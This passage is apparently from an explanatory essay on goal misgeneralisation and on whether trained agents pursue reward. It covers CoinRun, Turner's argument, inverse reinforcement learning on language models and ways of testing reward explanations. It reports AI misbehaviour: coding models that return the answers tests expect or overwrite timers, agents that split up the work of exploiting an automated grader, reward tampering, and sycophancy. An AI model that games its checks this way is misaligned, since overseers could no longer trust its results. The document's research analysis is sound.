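"The actor wants to go right" is itself an inference from behaviour. To make it more precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two descriptions of a trajectory, one as an attempt to maximise some reward function and the other as the product of a fixed rule with no goal. In a small gridworld, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent that walked to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. It also needs a prior over possible goals, which brings back the problem of choosing between rewards that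 fit the same behaviour.

### Predicting goals from training

Brown and Young (2026) later tried to predict which goal an agent will learn in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to find an object with a certain shape and colour in small mazes, then trained most of them again with a different object as the goal. Afterwards, they put every agent in mazes with two objects, in 276 combinations, and recorded which object it reached first.

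The choices were orderly, though the training reward did not require this. Brown and Young gave each object a score and modelled the odds of choosing one object over another using the difference between their scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice 89.73% of the time for pairs left out of the fitting. These scores amount to a fairly good inferred reward function, but they differ from the training reward, which assigned value to only one object in each round.

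Agents trained on one goal and then another kept valuing features of the first goal, even when those features no longer earned reward. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and the new goal's other feature less. Reversing the order of the goals could change an agent's final preferences considerably. Looking only at the most recent reward function would miss these effects.

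Brown and Young therefore explain an agent's goals with a simplified simulation of its training. Their model replaces the network's weights with a few numbers that describe what the agent values, and adjusts them towards higher reward in each round. It predicts the agents' preferences well, including for kinds of training sequence it was not fitted to. This explanation still includes the reward function, along with the order of training and the learner's tendency to notice some features more than others. The features it notices most may differ between setups. Brown and Young's agents generalised more by shape than by colour, whereas the agent that chose the yellow gem generalised by colour.

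Another approach changes the training objective. Suppose the coin is in an unusual place in one training level out of 10,000. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 10 points on that level, or 0.001 on average, so training does little to correct it. Training that focuses on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return would give that level much more weight. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that approximately maximising expected return allows goal misgeneralisation, while approximately minimising worst-case expected regret does not. In gridworld experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, although they didn't always find the policy the theory requires.

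### Does the agent want the number?

The CoinRun agents pursued something that had accompanied the rewarded outcome. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues against some people's expectation that very capable agents will pursue the reward signal itself, and take control of whatever produces it if they can. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward.

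Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Turner's argument starts from the learning rule, under which a reward changes the network so that the rewarded actions become more likely in similar situations. The robot was processing information about rubbish and bins when it earned those rewards, so training should mostly strengthen those computations, and it doesn't automatically create thoughts about reward. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it will have a strong tendency to put rubbish away but none to press buttons. Pressing the button would make the robot more likely to press it again, but that is a reason to press it only if the robot already wants to become that way. A clever robot might even avoid the button, because pressing it would lead the robot to care about buttons and leave rubbish on the floor.

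Turner argues that training selects for everything that goes with reward as strongly as for reward itself, so the fact that it selects for agents that get a lot of reward doesn't show that they want reward. If only the goal is red, for example, training favours agents that head for red things just as much as agents that want reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive fitness, yet people mostly care about other things. Langosco and colleagues make the same comparison, giving food and love as examples of those other things.

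Turner also claims that reward works as a schedule of reinforcement that builds habits and goals into the network, not as a measure of how good an outcome is. He thinks designers should choose rewards with that in mind.

The inference from the learning rule to the robot's thoughts is the least secure part of the argument. Turner at first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but later corrected this because it isn't true in general for policy gradients. An update changes whichever weights make the action more likely, whether or not they were responsible for it. Turner thinks that networks learn more easily when they can build on concepts they already have, which is plausible but has to be tested by experiment. The point about selection doesn't resolve the question either, because if training selects equally for reward and for tidy floors, that is no reason to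 expect the robot to want tidy floors rather than reward.

### When reward is the target

Some learning algorithms provably find the policy with the highest return. If a cupboard in the courier's building held a lever worth 1,000 points, such an algorithm would train the robot to go to it. Like the proof for drQ, these proofs assume that the agent tries everything often enough. Turner answers that a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. This is convincing for a robot but less so for a program that can fail millions of times in simulation. If an agent might hit the button by accident early in training, he advises keeping the button out of its reach until it can foresee the effects.

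Planners are a clearer exception, and in 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy gradients without a model of the world. The aircraft planner does maximise its reward function, but it wouldn't tamper with the reward tree if it could, because it scores predicted flights with its current tree, and swapping in a more generous one wouldn't improve the flying by that standard. A planner that instead predicted the reward it would receive would have a reason to tamper. AIXI, a theoretical agent that can't be built, is this kind of planner, and Turner grants that it would seize control of its reward.

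A policy gradient can also train a network that itself learns or plans. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and they occasionally swap places. A network with no inputs and no memory can only learn a fixed habit, such as pulling the left lever. A network that remembers its last pull and sees the reward can learn to repeat a pull that was rewarded and switch after one that wasn't. After training, with its weights fixed, it still switches levers when the reward moves. The reward it sees is therefore part of the reason it chooses a lever, even though the algorithm that trained it had no model of the world. In richer tasks, the learned procedure could include predicting and comparing outcomes.

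This shows that the type of training algorithm doesn't determine whether the trained agent pursues reward, but it doesn't show that the agent will pursue the *training* reward. The network with the levers follows the displayed payoff, so it would also follow a false one. Langosco and colleagues also note that a network may learn to optimise for an inner objective that differs from the one its designers specified.

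### Cheating on the test

Language models trained on programming tasks sometimes cheat, for example by writing a program that just returns the answers the tests expect. People call this *reward hacking*. In 2025 Turner argued that it isn't necessarily evidence that the models pursue reward, because the term covers two different behaviours. One is finding an unintended way to produce output that scores well, and the other is trying to increase the score for its own sake. Returning the expected answers is the first kind, and his essay was about the second. He pointed to an experiment in which a language model had the chance to rewrite its own reward function and hardly ever did.

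The distinction is sound but can be hard to apply. Suppose a model's reward depends on how fast its program runs, and the model overwrites the timer to always read zero. We could describe the timer as an input to the reward, like a covered camera, or as part of the reward function. What the model writes doesn't resolve this, as Turner accepts. A model that writes "this should get a high reward" may be pursuing the reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, or it may be repeating a common phrase about AI.

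METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident from that year that raises the same difficulty. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests divided up the work of learning how to exploit the automated system that judged their answers. An agent that wanted a high score would do this, but so would one that wanted to pass the test or to finish an impossible task by any means available.

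Turner was right that training on a reward doesn't by definition produce an agent that pursues it, and CoinRun is enough to show this. His claim that reward doesn't measure how good an outcome is fits how policy gradients use reward, but not the aircraft planner, which ranks possible flights by their reward. A learned reward can also be a model of what people prefer even when it is used to reinforce behaviour.

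The prediction that trained systems won't primarily pursue the reward signal remains unsettled. Turner himself considers systems that do so more likely than he did in 2022. His original argument assumed that an agent has other goals long before it has any concept of reward. But a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before its reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. He still expects that ordinary training alone won't produce a reward optimiser. The main evidence so far is that models rarely tamper with their reward, but a model could pursue a high score without tampering.

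### Inferring what a language model pursues

If the training reward doesn't settle what a language model pursues, we can try to infer its goals from its behaviour. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning to two small Pythia language models, with 70 and 410 million parameters. They trained the models on a known reward, from a classifier that penalises toxic text, and then tried to recover that reward from the models' answers. To do this, they fitted a reward model to score non-toxic answers from a model after training higher than toxic answers from before training. They trained only the last layer of the reward model, using a loss that penalised wrong orderings more heavily.

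On labelled test sentences, the inferred rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic text with an accuracy of 84.15% for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one, slightly better than the classifier that had supplied the true reward. A perfect copy of the training reward would have made the same mistakes as that classifier. The accuracy therefore measures how well the inferred reward matches people's judgements of toxicity, which isn't quite the same as how well it recovers the reward the model was trained on. The researchers had also chosen examples that differed in toxicity, so the comparison wasn't designed to detect other habits that training might have changed.

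A better test was to train new models on the inferred reward. These are the probabilities of toxic output on a standard set of prompts:

| | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.38% | 23.65% |
| Trained on the true reward | 6.71% | 22.16% |
| Trained on the inferred reward | 6.15% | 22.29% |

Training on the inferred reward had much the same effect as training on the true one, though neither had much effect on the larger model. This supports the inferred reward as a historical explanation of the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the language model represents anything like this reward when it writes.

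The fitted rewards also varied. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting and compared eight versions that performed about equally well. Some mostly penalised toxic text, while others mostly rewarded harmless text. The researchers regard this variation as a strength, because a developer can pick the version that suits the purpose. But it is a weakness for explaining the model, because we can't tell from its behaviour which version, if any, describes it.

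Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, start from a theory of how people balance honesty and kindness. Someone has baked a cake that the speaker would give one star out of five, and asks how it tasted. The speaker can choose among eight phrases, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The theory gives each phrase $u$ a utility

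$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}}(u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}(u),$$

and speakers choose phrases with probabilities proportional to $e^{\alpha U}$. The first term is high if the listener can work out the true rating, the second if the phrase makes the listener think the rating is high, and the third if the speaker comes across as having a particular mixture of honesty and kindness. The weights $\omega$ play the part of an inferred reward with three named components.

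The researchers fitted the weights to the choices of commercial language models. Telling a model to be informative or to make people feel good shifted the weights in the expected directions, and more strongly than the same instructions shift people's. On choices not used in the fitting, the average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights. This is a modest success, because random weights are easy to beat.

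They also followed two open models, Qwen and Llama, through further training with two sets of preference data and two methods. The largest changes in the weights came in the first quarter of training. The runs with reinforcement learning all used ArmoRM, the reward model with named objectives, as the reward. Even so, Qwen ended up with more weight on being informative than Llama did, with either set of data. The starting model seemed to matter more than the preference data or the training method. This fits the formula for penalised training, which includes a term for the starting model. But the models trained for only one pass through the data, and longer training might have brought them closer together.

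Murthy and colleagues point out that the theory comes from studies of people, and its three goals may not best describe a language model. A language model could also make choices that fit the weights without computing any of the three utilities.

Researchers can test such methods by training a model to have a particular objective and asking auditors who don't know the objective to find it. They can then check the auditors' answer, as the aircraft researchers could compare a learned tree with the oracle's formula. Joselowitz and colleagues had a known reward, but they also knew what they were looking for. Murthy and colleagues propose trying their method on models trained to be sycophantic, including one from Marks and colleagues (2025). They guess that a sycophantic model will put a lot of weight on appearing kind and little on being informative or on actually making the listener feel good.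 So far they have seen this pattern only in models instructed to make people feel good.

### Testing a reward explanation

The right test of an explanation depends on what it claims. If it claims that the penalty for water shaped the courier's policy, we can retrain the robot with a different penalty and see whether it takes another route. Gaebler and colleagues did something similar when they changed single weights in a readable reward and retrained their language models.

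An explanation that the robot now avoids water has to predict what the robot does when water appears without the features that usually accompany it, and when those features appear without water. In the training building every dry floor had a carpet, so a tester needs a wet carpet and a dry bare floor. A robot that crosses the wet carpet and avoids the dry bare floor is using carpet to choose its route. The permeable wall in CoinRun provided the same kind of test, because "go right" and "go to the wall" predict the same behaviour until the agent can pass through the wall. However, the tester has to think of the alternative explanations, and a passed test rules out only those that predict different behaviour in that test, so a robot that passes the carpet test may still be avoiding shiny surfaces.

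A more direct test is to intervene inside the network. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of activity in a CoinRun agent that seems to represent the coin's position. The researcher could change this pattern to what it would be if the coin were on a ledge further back, without changing the picture on the screen. If the agent turns round and heads for the empty ledge, the pattern helps to steer it, and "it is going for the coin" describes part of how it chooses. If the agent keeps running right, the network may represent the coin without using that representation, or it may use another one that the researcher missed. The researcher also needs to test random changes of the same size, because disruption alone may make the agent turn round.

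Heat maps can't replace this test. When Langosco and colleagues mapped which pixels the critic was sensitive to, the wall stood out at least as much as the coin. Removing the coin from the picture left the critic's estimate practically unchanged, although a reader who saw any highlighting on the coin could have concluded that the critic valued it.
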